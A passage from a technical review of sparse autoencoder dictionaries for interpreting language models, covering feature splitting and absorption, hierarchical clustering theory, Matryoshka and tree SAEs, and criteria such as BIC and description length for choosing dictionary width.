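Both dictionaries are exact, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it favours nine latents. A dictionary with seven or eight latents can already use the spare ones for the most common combinations, while a tenth would go unused. Widening therefore leads to a definite final set in this example, much as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, but it is the wrong set because the network was built from six features. If a wide dictionary stopped splitting features, that would not prove that it had found the true ones.

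Dorrell shows that the penalty can have this effect without any extra width when one feature implies another. Suppose a dog has the activation vector d, and a labrador has d + l, where l is perpendicular to d. The natural choice is two latents pointing along d and l, which gives a penalty of 2 on labradors. If the second latent points along d + l instead, the penalty on labradors drops to 1.41. The dog latent is then inactive on labradors but active on all other dogs. This is called feature absorption.

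More generally, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under this penalty never contains a latent that is active only while another one is. He checked 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke his conditions. An SAE of this kind can't have latents for a broad feature and its narrower cases at the same time, even if the network has both, so we can infer little about the network from the disappearance of a broad latent.

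Adding a feature to an input can show whether a dictionary has learned compounds. If a blue object becomes a blue square, the six-latent dictionary keeps its blue latent active and activates a second one, whereas a dictionary with a latent for each combination has to switch to a different latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applied this check to synthetic data with known directions, comparing the latents active on a combined input with those active on each feature alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs passed, so widening a dictionary does not always produce compounds.

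### Broad latents that come back

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for a true set of features. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. It also assumes that no small group of these directions comes close to cancelling out, which rules out near-duplicates, and that features occur in every combination of K, with strengths that vary freely.

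Under these assumptions, no dictionary that follows the same rule against near-duplicates can rebuild all the vectors with fewer than K active latents. Any such dictionary narrower than M needs at least 2K active latents. A dictionary with exactly M latents and K active has to be the original one, apart from the order of its latents. M would then be the right width in the sense that it is the smallest width that rebuilds all the vectors at the lowest possible L0.

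The coloured shapes show why the theorem needs its assumptions. Blue and square always had strength 1, so one direction could stand for both. If an object could also have the activation vector 3 × blue + 1 × square, the blue-square latent would point in the wrong direction for it, and covering every possible ratio would take an unlimited number of compounds. Some combinations were also missing, since no object was both red and blue. Experiments would have to establish whether features in a real network vary and combine as freely as the theorem requires. Dorrell's case of one latent per data point is compatible with the theorem, because he considers a finite set of points, penalises the size of activations and allows near-duplicates.

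Because real activation vectors are never exact sums and M is unknown, Peng and colleagues also prove a result about dictionaries that are too narrow. If L0 is set correctly and no feature always implies another, such a dictionary recovers the most common features, and wider ones keep these and add rarer ones. A too-narrow dictionary is guaranteed to recover any feature that occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the m most common combined. A companion theorem covers families in which a narrow feature always implies a broad one. It predicts that a wide enough dictionary will have latents for both, so a broad latent that splits should eventually return as the dictionary widens.

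Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every wider dictionary, at the same similarity threshold of 0.7. The wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the narrow ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. When they ran k-means with increasing K, the clusters got smaller, because a partition can't keep a broad group alongside its parts as a dictionary can.

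One latent also disappeared and came back as the dictionary was widened. At width 512, a latent for words starting with "a" was active on 88% to 100% of the examples in each of four subgroups, such as words starting with "ab". At 2,048, its successor was still active on every example in one subgroup but on only 24% to 39% of those in the others, which were mostly covered by latents of their own. At 131,072, a single latent was again active on at least 93% of each subgroup, alongside separate latents for the subgroups.

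The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries as many active latents as the widest. They concluded that splitting may mainly be a sign that L0, the average number of active latents, is too low. In their main series, L0 rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries got wider, whereas in Leask and colleagues' series it stayed near 43. Peng and colleagues also think the penalty in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries was too high, which would explain why the latents for San Francisco landmarks in those dictionaries have similar directions.

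This evidence has limits. About 30% of the directions at 4,096 did not persist. When Peng and colleagues analyse narrow dictionaries as mixtures of atoms, they use the latents of their widest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, and a still wider dictionary might split those latents. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i², their theorem guarantees only that a dictionary a hundred times as wide will recover about ten times as many features, though their simulations did much better. A vector that summarises a whole text may also be organised differently from the activation vector of a single token inside a language model.

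### Are the finest latents the true ones?

The finest latents may be the true features, but a sparsity penalty can also produce such latents when the network has no matching features, as the coloured shapes show. The base64 and "the" latents support treating the finest latents as real, since the model's predictions differ from one to the next. Bricken and colleagues also gave a reason why a model might benefit from such specific features. If it stored "the" and "physics" separately, its prediction would have to be the sum of what each one supports, while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics could allow a sharper prediction. They conceded, however, that their sparsity penalty might be pushing the dictionary towards such latents.

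Many of the finest latents in Leask and colleagues' wide dictionaries are more plausibly compounds. The meta-SAE results are direct evidence for this, and the penalty provides a known mechanism. But the fine latents may not all be compounds, since 45% remains unexplained and some meta-latents may be averages. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very wide dictionaries.

The remaining possibility is that there is no correct number of latents. This is most plausible for features that span several dimensions, because the number of latents per feature then depends on the shape the latents are given. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested SAEs with grouped latents on synthetic data with 256 known features. On average, a 16-dimensional feature took up 1.2 groups when each group had 16 latents and 2.1 groups when each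 had 8. The number of groups per feature therefore depended on group size, even though the number of features was fixed.

If the data determine the width m, the user still has to choose a resolution and a stopping rule. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a dictionary that grows until no new regions of activation space turn up at a chosen resolution. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it stopped at 42 regions for computer code and 73 for chat. An earlier run with a different resolution setting and a lower cap on the data gave 30 and 72.

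These experiments show that widening an SAE at a fixed penalty is a poor way to find a definite set of features in a language model, but none of them establishes that no such set exists. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a better choice of L0 would remove some of the splitting. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on language-model dictionaries with a higher L0 and longer training could separate the two explanations. If tight sparsity causes the compounds, the latents should become harder to take apart. One of Peng and colleagues' embedding models shows an early sign of this. The median similarity between latents for different word beginnings was 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents and twice the L0.

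## Nested groupings without a privileged level

If widening a dictionary splits broad latents into narrower ones, dictionaries of different widths might be levels of a single hierarchy. Researchers would then not need to find a correct width, just as biologists don't need to choose between genera and species. Statisticians have proved that one kind of hierarchy of groups is unique, although none of its levels is special. This result helps with dictionaries only if their latents form such a hierarchy.

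### A tree instead of a number

Agglomerative clustering builds a hierarchy of groups. It starts with every object in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until only one group is left. The user picks a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage, for example, uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. A tree diagram called a dendrogram shows each merger at a height equal to the distance between the two groups merged.

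The user never has to specify K, the number of clusters. Merging the eight numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 at distance 1 leaves four pairs. Merging at distance 3 (1 with 4 and 21 with 24) then leaves two groups, and merging at distance 15 (5 with 20) leaves one.

The data and the linkage rule determine the tree, but anyone who needs a single partition still has to choose a height at which to cut it. The earlier limits of 2 and 10 on the difference between neighbours were two such cuts, giving four groups and two groups respectively. The two-group partition lasts over a wider range of heights, from 3 to 15, but preferring it for that reason adds a rule that single linkage doesn't contain.

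The statistician John Hartigan defined a similar tree for the probability distribution behind the data. The distribution's density is high where objects are common and low where they are rare. The clusters at level λ are the connected pieces of the region where the density is at least λ. As λ falls, these pieces grow and merge. Two clusters from different levels are therefore either nested or separate, and the clusters from all levels form a tree.

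Sometimes no single level shows every cluster. Suppose a density has peaks of height 10, 9 and 3, and dips to 5 between the two tall peaks and to 1 between them and the low one. A level between 5 and 9 separates the tall peaks but is above the low one, while a level between 1 and 3 includes the low peak but merges the tall ones. Only the whole tree shows all three, and it has a definite number of peaks. But a finite sample also has accidental bumps, so the analyst has to decide how large a bump must be to count.

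### One tree from three conditions

How much of the tree depends on the method? Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, started from Jon Kleinberg's proof that no method returning a single partition can meet three plausible conditions. They let the method return a whole dendrogram instead, including the heights of the mergers, and showed that exactly one method then meets three related conditions:

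1. If the data consist of two objects at distance δ, they merge at height δ.
2. If one data set can be mapped into another without increasing any distance, no pair merges at a greater height in the second than in the first. Several objects may land on the same one.
3. No two objects merge below the smallest distance in the data.

Single linkage is the only method that meets the conditions, mainly because the second condition implies that neither moving objects closer together nor adding new ones can delay a merger.

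The eight numbers show how the proof works. One can get from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, 3 and 1. Each step taken alone is a data set of two objects, so by condition 1 its ends merge at the length of the step. Adding the remaining numbers can't raise these heights, so 0 and 5 are together by height 3. To see that they can't be together any earlier, collapse each of the four pairs into a single point. This only shortens distances, so by condition 2 it can't raise any merger height. The smallest distance between the four points is 3, and by condition 3 none of them merge below that. So 0 and 5 merge at exactly 3, and the same argument puts the merger of the two halves at 15. In general, two objects merge at the height

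u(x, x′) = the smallest r such that one can get from x to x′ through the data in steps no longer than r

The theorem singles out one tree but none of its levels, so even without a true K, the structure in the data need not be vague or invented by the analyst.

But the tree is unique only if one accepts the conditions, and other popular linkage rules break them. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between members of two groups, and average linkage uses the mean distance. On the eight numbers, all three rules produce the same partitions but at different heights:

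| Merger | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers into pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs into groups of four | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Groups of four into one | 15 | 20 | 25 |

A cut at height 4 therefore gives two groups with single linkage and four with complete linkage. With other data, the partitions differ even for the same number of groups. Given 0, 4, 9 and 15, single linkage merges 0 and 4, then adds 9 and finally 15. After merging 0 and 4, the other two rules merge 9 with 15 instead, so their two groups are {0, 4} and {9, 15}.

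Carlsson and Mémoli use a triangle to show that complete linkage breaks the second condition. If its sides are AB = 5, AC = 3 and BC = 4, then A and C merge at height 3. If AB shrinks to 2, A and B merge first and C joins them only at height 4, so shortening one distance has raised the height at which A and C merge. Complete linkage is also unstable. When three objects lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and tied mergers happen together, all three merge at height 1. If the last object moves to 2.01, it joins at height 2.01. With single linkage, if no distance changes by more than a given amount, no merger height does either.

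Practitioners nevertheless tend to prefer complete and average linkage because single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a string of intermediate objects joins groups that seem separate. Single linkage gives a long row of objects spaced 1 apart the same dendrogram as a compact set in which every distance is 1. Carlsson and Mémoli concede the point and take it as a sign that a good method should account for density. As a sample grows, the single-linkage tree converges to one that depends only on where objects can occur, not on how often they occur there. Single linkage therefore doesn't recover Hartigan's tree, although a modified version called robust single linkage does.

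Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any data, so getting one does not show that the data have a hierarchy. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 25 all merge at height 1. If we jitter them slightly, the merge heights spread out and intermediate levels appear, but these levels reflect only the jitter.

### Dictionaries of rising width

Unlike a partition, a single dictionary could in principle hold an entire hierarchy. For the eight numbers, seven latents could represent the four pairs, the two groups of four and the whole set. Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since broad latents persisted alongside narrow ones. If a network's features formed a finite hierarchy, the right width could be the total number of features at all levels. The lack of a privileged level in a dendrogram therefore does not rule out a correct m.

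The dictionaries would be levels of a tree only if each latent in a wider dictionary had exactly one parent in the narrower one. Bricken and colleagues looked for such links between their dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations twice, first on the tokens where one latent was active and then on the tokens where the other was, and linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4. Starting from three latents for technical text in the narrowest dictionary, they found a structure "more complex than a tree", in which latents at one width both split and merged to form the latents at the next.

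Merging two latents can produce a narrower one, probably because narrow dictionaries often had latents for one token in any context, or for one context whatever the token, while wider dictionaries had latents for a token in a context. A latent for "the" in physics text is a special case of both "the" and physics text, so it has two natural parents. Likewise, among the coloured shapes, a blue square belongs under both "blue" and "square". One can divide the shapes by colour first or by shape first, and neither tree is more correct. A better linkage rule would not help, because a tree allows each node only one parent.

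This evidence depends, however, on a threshold of 0.4, which Bricken and colleagues chose to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing the richness of the splitting. A stricter threshold would remove links and might leave something closer to a tree. Their result makes an exact tree unlikely but doesn't measure how far the latents are from one.

Feature absorption, which makes a broad latent inactive on cases that a narrower one covers, is another reason why a wide dictionary does not simply refine a narrow one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied latents for the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a component for the letter S. Switching this latent off damaged the model's ability to name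 the first letter, but it no longer did so once the researchers had removed that component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption also appeared in a toy example with four features and four latents as soon as one feature occurred only together with another, which fits Dorrell's argument that absorption needs no extra width. In a tree of groups, "short" would lie inside "starts with S", but after absorption the two latents are active on different words.

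### Training several widths together

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, so a different training method might restore the missing levels. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The narrowest consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activation vector without help from the latents beyond it. Apart from a term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

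L(x) = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents.

The earlier example of dogs (d) and labradors (d + l) shows why this works. Suppose d and l have length 1, and the narrowest dictionary has room for a dog latent but not a labrador latent. Its squared error on labradors is 2 if the dog latent is inactive on them and 1 if it is active. The dog latent therefore stays active, and the wider dictionary can add a latent along l. But nesting can introduce its own distortion. If one dog in five is a labrador, the single direction that best reconstructs all dogs leans about 13 degrees from d towards l.

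Bussmann and colleagues tested the method at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared it with an ordinary SAE of the BatchTopK type, which fixes L0 on average instead of for every token. The table shows the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
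| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Nesting thus removed most of the absorption, but it slightly reduced accuracy and made training take about 50% longer. The same effect appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and still had a broad latent for female words that was active on it.

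These results show that much of the disorder in ordinary wide dictionaries comes from the training method, but not that the network has five levels. The researchers chose the nested widths in advance, making each block of added latents about twice as large as the one before. Drawing the widths at random during training did only slightly worse on Gemma 2 2B. The choice of widths might matter more if the network had a few sharply separated levels, but this is weak evidence against such levels because the fixed widths may not have matched them.

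A hierarchy that is really in the network should also reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents return across training runs or at other sparsity levels. Single linkage avoids this problem because the same distances always give the same tree.

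### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE nests whole dictionaries but doesn't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build in these links. Each latent in a top-level SAE has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. A sublatent can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active sublatent. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

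The hierarchical SAE was trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. One latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The hierarchical SAE had lower reconstruction error and less absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE with as many latents as the hierarchical one had at its top level. The lower error is weak support for a hierarchy, since the hierarchical SAE had many more units in total and could use 64 of them at once, compared with 32 for the ordinary SAE.

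A test across languages is more informative. Ordinary SAEs often have separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as one for a full stop in English and another for a full stop in French. Muchane and colleagues had 1,000 English passages translated and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. 16 latents would differ if the two versions shared none. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 differed in the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 in the ordinary one. Between English and German, the averages were 9.4 and 10.9. The top-level latents were therefore somewhat more general, but most of the duplication remained.

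Some of the links are also unexpected in a hierarchy of concepts. A latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area. Stanford would fit equally well under universities, but the design gives each sublatent a single parent, so it can't show whether the network's own features form a tree.

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy and try to record it. They trained four SAEs together at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 50 each. Every 5,000 training steps, the method assigns each latent a parent, which is the most similar latent in the next narrower dictionary. A penalty pushes each parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the sum of its children's, and the method sometimes swaps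 a parent for its children during training. This produces separate trees. One runs from science and technology to scientific disciplines, and then to a latent for words like "science" and another for names like "biology".

To check the links, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was. The mismatch between this prediction and the parent's actual activity was 21.3 with the full method and 29.7 without the penalty, but a child could still be active without its parent. The widest dictionary scored 0.922 on a test where higher values mean less absorption, compared with 0.844 for an ordinary SAE of the same width, and explained almost the same share of variance (71.0% against 71.2%). The method also leaves the least similar 20% of latents without a parent. The researchers chose that percentage, so it doesn't estimate how many features stand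 alone.

These two designs differ in what a narrow unit represents. In the forest, each dictionary reconstructs the activation vector on its own, so a labrador latent has to represent both the dog part and the labrador part. In Muchane and colleagues' design, the labrador sublatent only adds what the dog latent leaves out. The same tree of concepts can therefore correspond to two different sets of dictionary directions.

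With both designs, researchers also have to choose the number of levels and the number of latents at each level, whereas for an ordinary SAE they choose only m. Single linkage needs none of these settings. Nobody has proved a result like Carlsson and Mémoli's that would single out one hierarchy of latents.

### When is one latent the parent of another?

Many searches for hierarchies rely on activation coverage, the share of a narrow latent's active tokens on which a broad latent is also active. If "labrador" is active only where "dog" is, "dog" looks like its parent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that high coverage is not enough to establish this relationship. One latent in the study was active on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet most of the more specific latents that could be interpreted had perfect coverage with it. A latent for times such as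 "today" and "morning" also appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those unrelated words.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. For each child, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates the child's tokens from all others. The directions of both parent and child must align with this probe. The time latent meets this condition for its real children, such as a latent for "Monday", but does not for the political one. They still require coverage because alignment alone can also admit false parents. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, presumably because of the spelling, and coverage rules out this kind of false parent.

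Their Tree SAE has the tree built in. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each level must improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. Training moves latents that have stopped activating to parents that need more children. The researchers trained versions with two and four levels on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. They counted a parent-child pair as valid if both latents were among the five best aligned with the child's probe. The Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than a Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary TopK SAE. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly divided the parent's cases between them, like groups in a partition.

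Even so, some of the built-in pairs failed the alignment condition, and the Tree SAE had more unused latents than the others, which Cao and colleagues blame on the rigid tree. They also searched for valid pairs using four versions of Bricken and colleagues' similarity measure, and the number they found on the same SAEs varied with the version. Choosing a measure is like choosing a linkage rule, except that a wrong measure can also link unrelated latents. Some of the extra parents in Bricken and colleagues' graph may be false links of this kind, but "the" in physics text would still have two parents under a perfect measure.

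## Criteria that pick a number, and why they disagree

Statisticians have devised dozens of criteria for picking K, for when someone needs a single partition instead of a whole dendrogram. Most compute a score for each K and take the K with the best score. The criteria give different values of K even on the eight numbers, because each measures something different. Researchers who apply similar criteria to dictionaries also get conflicting widths.

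### Six criteria for clusters

The table lists six common criteria and the number of clusters each one picks for the data set 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. As before, W(K) is the k-means error, and n is the number of objects.

| Criterion | What it computes | Which K it picks | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | W(K) | where the curve bends | 2 |
| Calinski-Harabasz index | [(W(1) − W(K)) / (K − 1)] / [W(K) / (n − K)] | highest value | 4 |
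| Mean silhouette | average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ) | highest value | 2 |
| Gap statistic | average ln W(K) for random data, minus ln W(K) | where it first stops rising | 2 |
| BIC | p ln n − 2 ln L | lowest value | 4, if K = 8 is excluded |
| Stability | disagreement between partitions of different samples | lowest value | 1, 2, 4 and 8 tie |

The elbow method picks K by eye, from the bend in a plot of W against K. *An Overview on Clustering Methods* (2012) gives the rule as stopping when another cluster "doesn't add sufficient information", which doesn't specify how much is sufficient. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, urges reviewers to reject conclusions based on the method because it has so little theoretical support. The whole numbers from 0 to 25 contain no groups, but W falls from 1,463 to 364, 162, 91 and 58 as K goes from 1 to 5, and a plot of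 these values bends sharply at 2 or 3. For points spread evenly along a line, W falls roughly as 1/K², and a curve of that shape always seems to have an elbow.

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, after adjusting both for the number of groups. The silhouette is computed for each object, and compares its average distance to the other members of its group with its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the object is much closer to its own group, and a value near 0 means that it lies on the border between the two. An object alone in its group is given a value of 0.

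The gap statistic compares the data with random data that have no groups, usually points spread evenly over the same range. It picks the first K at which the gap stops rising, with an allowance for chance. For evenly spread points, W falls about fourfold from K = 1 to K = 2 and a further 2.25-fold to K = 3. For the eight numbers, it falls 25-fold and then only 1.9-fold, so the rule stops at K = 2. This is before the ninefold fall from K = 3 to K = 4, compared with about 1.8-fold for evenly spread points.

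BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, treats each group as a Gaussian cloud. L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model, and p is the number of parameters in the model. If all groups have the same spread, p is 2K, and BIC is 53.7 for two groups and 50.4 for four. With eight groups, the likelihood grows without limit as the spread shrinks to zero, so BIC selects eight unless the analyst excludes it.

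### Two groups or four?

The silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index disagree most clearly. With two groups, the number 0 is on average 3.3 away from the rest of its group and 22.5 away from the other one, which gives a silhouette of 0.85. With four groups these distances are 1 and 4.5, and the silhouette is 0.78. The averages over all eight numbers are 0.85 and 0.75, so the silhouette prefers two groups. The Calinski-Harabasz index prefers four:

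CH(2) = (800 / 1) / (34 / 6) = 141

CH(4) = (832 / 3) / (2 / 4) = 555

The silhouette compares each group with its nearest neighbour. Splitting a group of four into pairs makes the groups tighter, but it also brings the nearest neighbour from about 20 away to about 4. The index instead measures separation by how far all the centres lie from the overall mean, which depends mostly on the large distance between the two halves. The split therefore hardly changes the separation, while the spread inside the groups falls seventeenfold.

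The two criteria would still disagree if the halves were farther apart. At a distance of a million, the silhouette would approach 1 for two groups and stay at 0.75 for four, while the index would still be almost four times as high for four groups as for two. If instead the members of each pair were 0.1 apart rather than 1, the silhouette would be 0.98 for four groups and 0.86 for two, so both criteria would choose four.

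Neither criterion is wrong on the original numbers, because "well separated" can mean separated from the nearest group or from the data as a whole. Hennig argues that researchers must decide what should make points belong together before they choose a clustering method. Biological species, for example, can vary greatly in how widely they are distributed, so a method that penalises large distances within a cluster suits them poorly.

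Some criteria do better than others when the right answer is known. In the classic comparison, Milligan and Cooper (1985) generated artificial datasets with two to five distinct clusters, ran four hierarchical methods on them, and tested 30 criteria. The Calinski-Harabasz index did best, finding the correct number in 390 of 432 cases, while several others did poorly. But the clusters were clearly separated and each dataset had one intended answer, so the results don't show which criteria work best on nested groups or on data without groups. For the evenly spaced whole numbers from 0 to 25, for example, the Calinski-Harabasz index is highest at 13 groups of two. It can't return a single group because it is undefined at K = 1.

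### What stability measures

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes choosing the K with the most stable result as a popular method. It seems to avoid the need to define a cluster. The analyst draws two samples from the same source, partitions both with the same K, and measures how much the partitions disagree. A wrong K should force the clustering algorithm to split or merge real groups, and it may do so differently each time.

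*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this reasoning fails for large samples. It proved that centre-based methods such as k-means are then stable if the quantity being minimised has a single best solution, and unstable if several solutions tie. Ties come from symmetries in the data, which may have nothing to do with the number of clusters.

Suppose a large sample contains each of the eight numbers about equally often. With K = 3, splitting the lower four and splitting the upper four are equally good, so the result depends on chance variation in the sample and is unstable. The same happens at K = 5, 6 and 7, where there are several equally good choices of which pairs to split. At K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 there is only one best partition, so the result is stable. If 25 becomes 25.5, the upper four are slightly more spread out, and the best partition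 into three splits them. In a large enough sample, three groups are now as stable as two, although the data have hardly changed.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later related stability to the borders between clusters. A partition is stable if few objects lie near its borders, but a stable partition can still have a border that runs through a crowded region, as in Hennig's evenly filled rectangle. They also showed that, without strong assumptions about the source of the data, nobody can guarantee that the stability measured in a finite sample is close to its true value.

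Stability remains useful as a warning, since an unstable partition is a poor basis for further work, whatever the reason.

### Looking for a bend in the error

The errors of Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries have no elbow, but plotting them against width on a linear axis can make one appear. The first doubling adds 768 latents and lowers the error by 0.50, while the last adds 49,152 and lowers it by only 0.07, so the curve drops steeply and then flattens. The apparent elbow moves as wider dictionaries are added to the plot, and it disappears on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space.

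Wider dictionaries have not produced a clearer bend in the loss curve. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic reported that training loss fell consistently as the number of latents grew into the single-digit millions, and warned that a lower loss does not necessarily mean more useful latents.

The Calinski-Harabasz index can be adapted to dictionaries by dividing the variance explained per latent by the remaining error. Doubling the width halves the variance explained per latent but reduces the error by less than a fifth, so the index would be highest for the narrowest of the eight dictionaries, and probably higher still for a narrower one. The index works for clusters because the right split can reduce the error many times over, but no doubling of the width does that in this series.

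The silhouette can't be applied unchanged to a sparse dictionary, because it requires each object to belong to one group, and a token with 43 active latents has no single group. The gap statistic requires comparison data without features. A language model with random weights could supply activation vectors, but these would still reflect patterns in the text, so they would not be fully equivalent to the evenly spread points used for comparison in clustering.

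### BIC for dictionaries

BIC at least puts a price on extra latents. Suppose the differences between the activation vectors and their reconstructions are independent Gaussian noise of equal size. Apart from a constant, the criterion is then

BIC(m) = N d ln(MSE) + p ln N

where N is the number of tokens, d the length of the activation vector, and p the number of weights in the SAE. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768. Each latent adds 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and a bias, or 1,537 quantities in all.

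Going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents lowers the error from 1.21 to 1.14. With the 300 million tokens that Leask and colleagues used for training, the two terms change as follows:

- The fit term falls by 300 million × 768 × ln(1.21 / 1.14), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰.
- The penalty rises by 49,152 × 1,537 × ln(300 million), or about 1.5 × 10⁹.

The gain from the last doubling is about nine times the penalty, so BIC selects the widest dictionary. The gain exceeds the penalty even more clearly for doublings at smaller widths. But with fewer than roughly 28 million tokens, the penalty for the last doubling would exceed the gain, and BIC would select 49,152 latents.

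The width BIC prefers also keeps rising as the sample grows. If each further doubling of the width cut the error by the same 6%, BIC would select about 790,000 latents with 300 million tokens and about 6.3 million with 3 billion. Theorems guarantee that, for suitable families of distributions, BIC finds the true number of components in a large enough sample, but the number it selects for these dictionaries has not converged.

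This calculation is only an illustration. Neighbouring tokens are related, so 300 million of them carry less information than the 300 million independent observations in the formula. The errors would also change with N. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that a wide dictionary would probably be undertrained on 28 million tokens, and the point at which the preference reverses would move.

The most serious omission is that BIC, as written here, penalizes the weights but not the activations. The SAE encodes each token as about 43 numbers and the latents they belong to. Over 300 million tokens, this comes to about 13 billion activations, compared with 151 million weights in the widest dictionary.

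### Counting the activations in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model that can transmit the data in the fewest bits, and this total can include the bits for both the dictionary and the activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Bricken and colleagues suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activation vectors in this sense. A wider dictionary takes more bits to describe, but it may allow sparser activations that take fewer.

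They tried this on synthetic data, made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, and plotted the total information against the reconstruction error for dictionaries of many widths. The curve "bounced" where the width matched the true number of factors. They wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

Later that year, Bricken and colleagues found that total information worked less well on their small language model, where it generally did not track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. A dictionary with hundreds of active latents and a low error could score better than a sparser one with a higher error. They went back to inspecting latents by hand, together with several other measures.

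Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed the idea into a procedure for choosing SAEs, which they call MDL-SAEs. One first fixes an acceptable error, then trains SAEs with different widths and L0 that meet it, and picks the one whose activations take the fewest bits. The number of bits per token is at most about

L0 (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of one activation and log₂ m the number needed to name one latent. The dictionary itself is sent only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible in a large sample, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out.

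Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula gives 1,405 bits per token for a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits by the same formula, although Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993. The SAE still gives the shortest description, but its reconstruction is inexact, while the other two are exact.

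The procedure found an optimum on images of handwritten digits. At the same error, narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest description, with latents for longer strokes that several digits could share. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this a bounce in non-synthetic data, but they trained on the images themselves, so the strokes are weak evidence about features inside a neural network. Anthropic's dictionaries for digit-classifying networks had instead found templates of whole digits.

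The formula reverses BIC's preference when applied to Leask and colleagues' dictionaries. Doubling the width adds one bit to the name of each active latent, or about 43 bits per token. Under the same assumption of Gaussian errors, the reduction in error saves 52 bits per token when the width doubles to 49,152 latents, but only 33 when it doubles again to 98,304. By this count, the dictionary with 49,152 latents would give the shortest description among the eight, and more data would not change the result.

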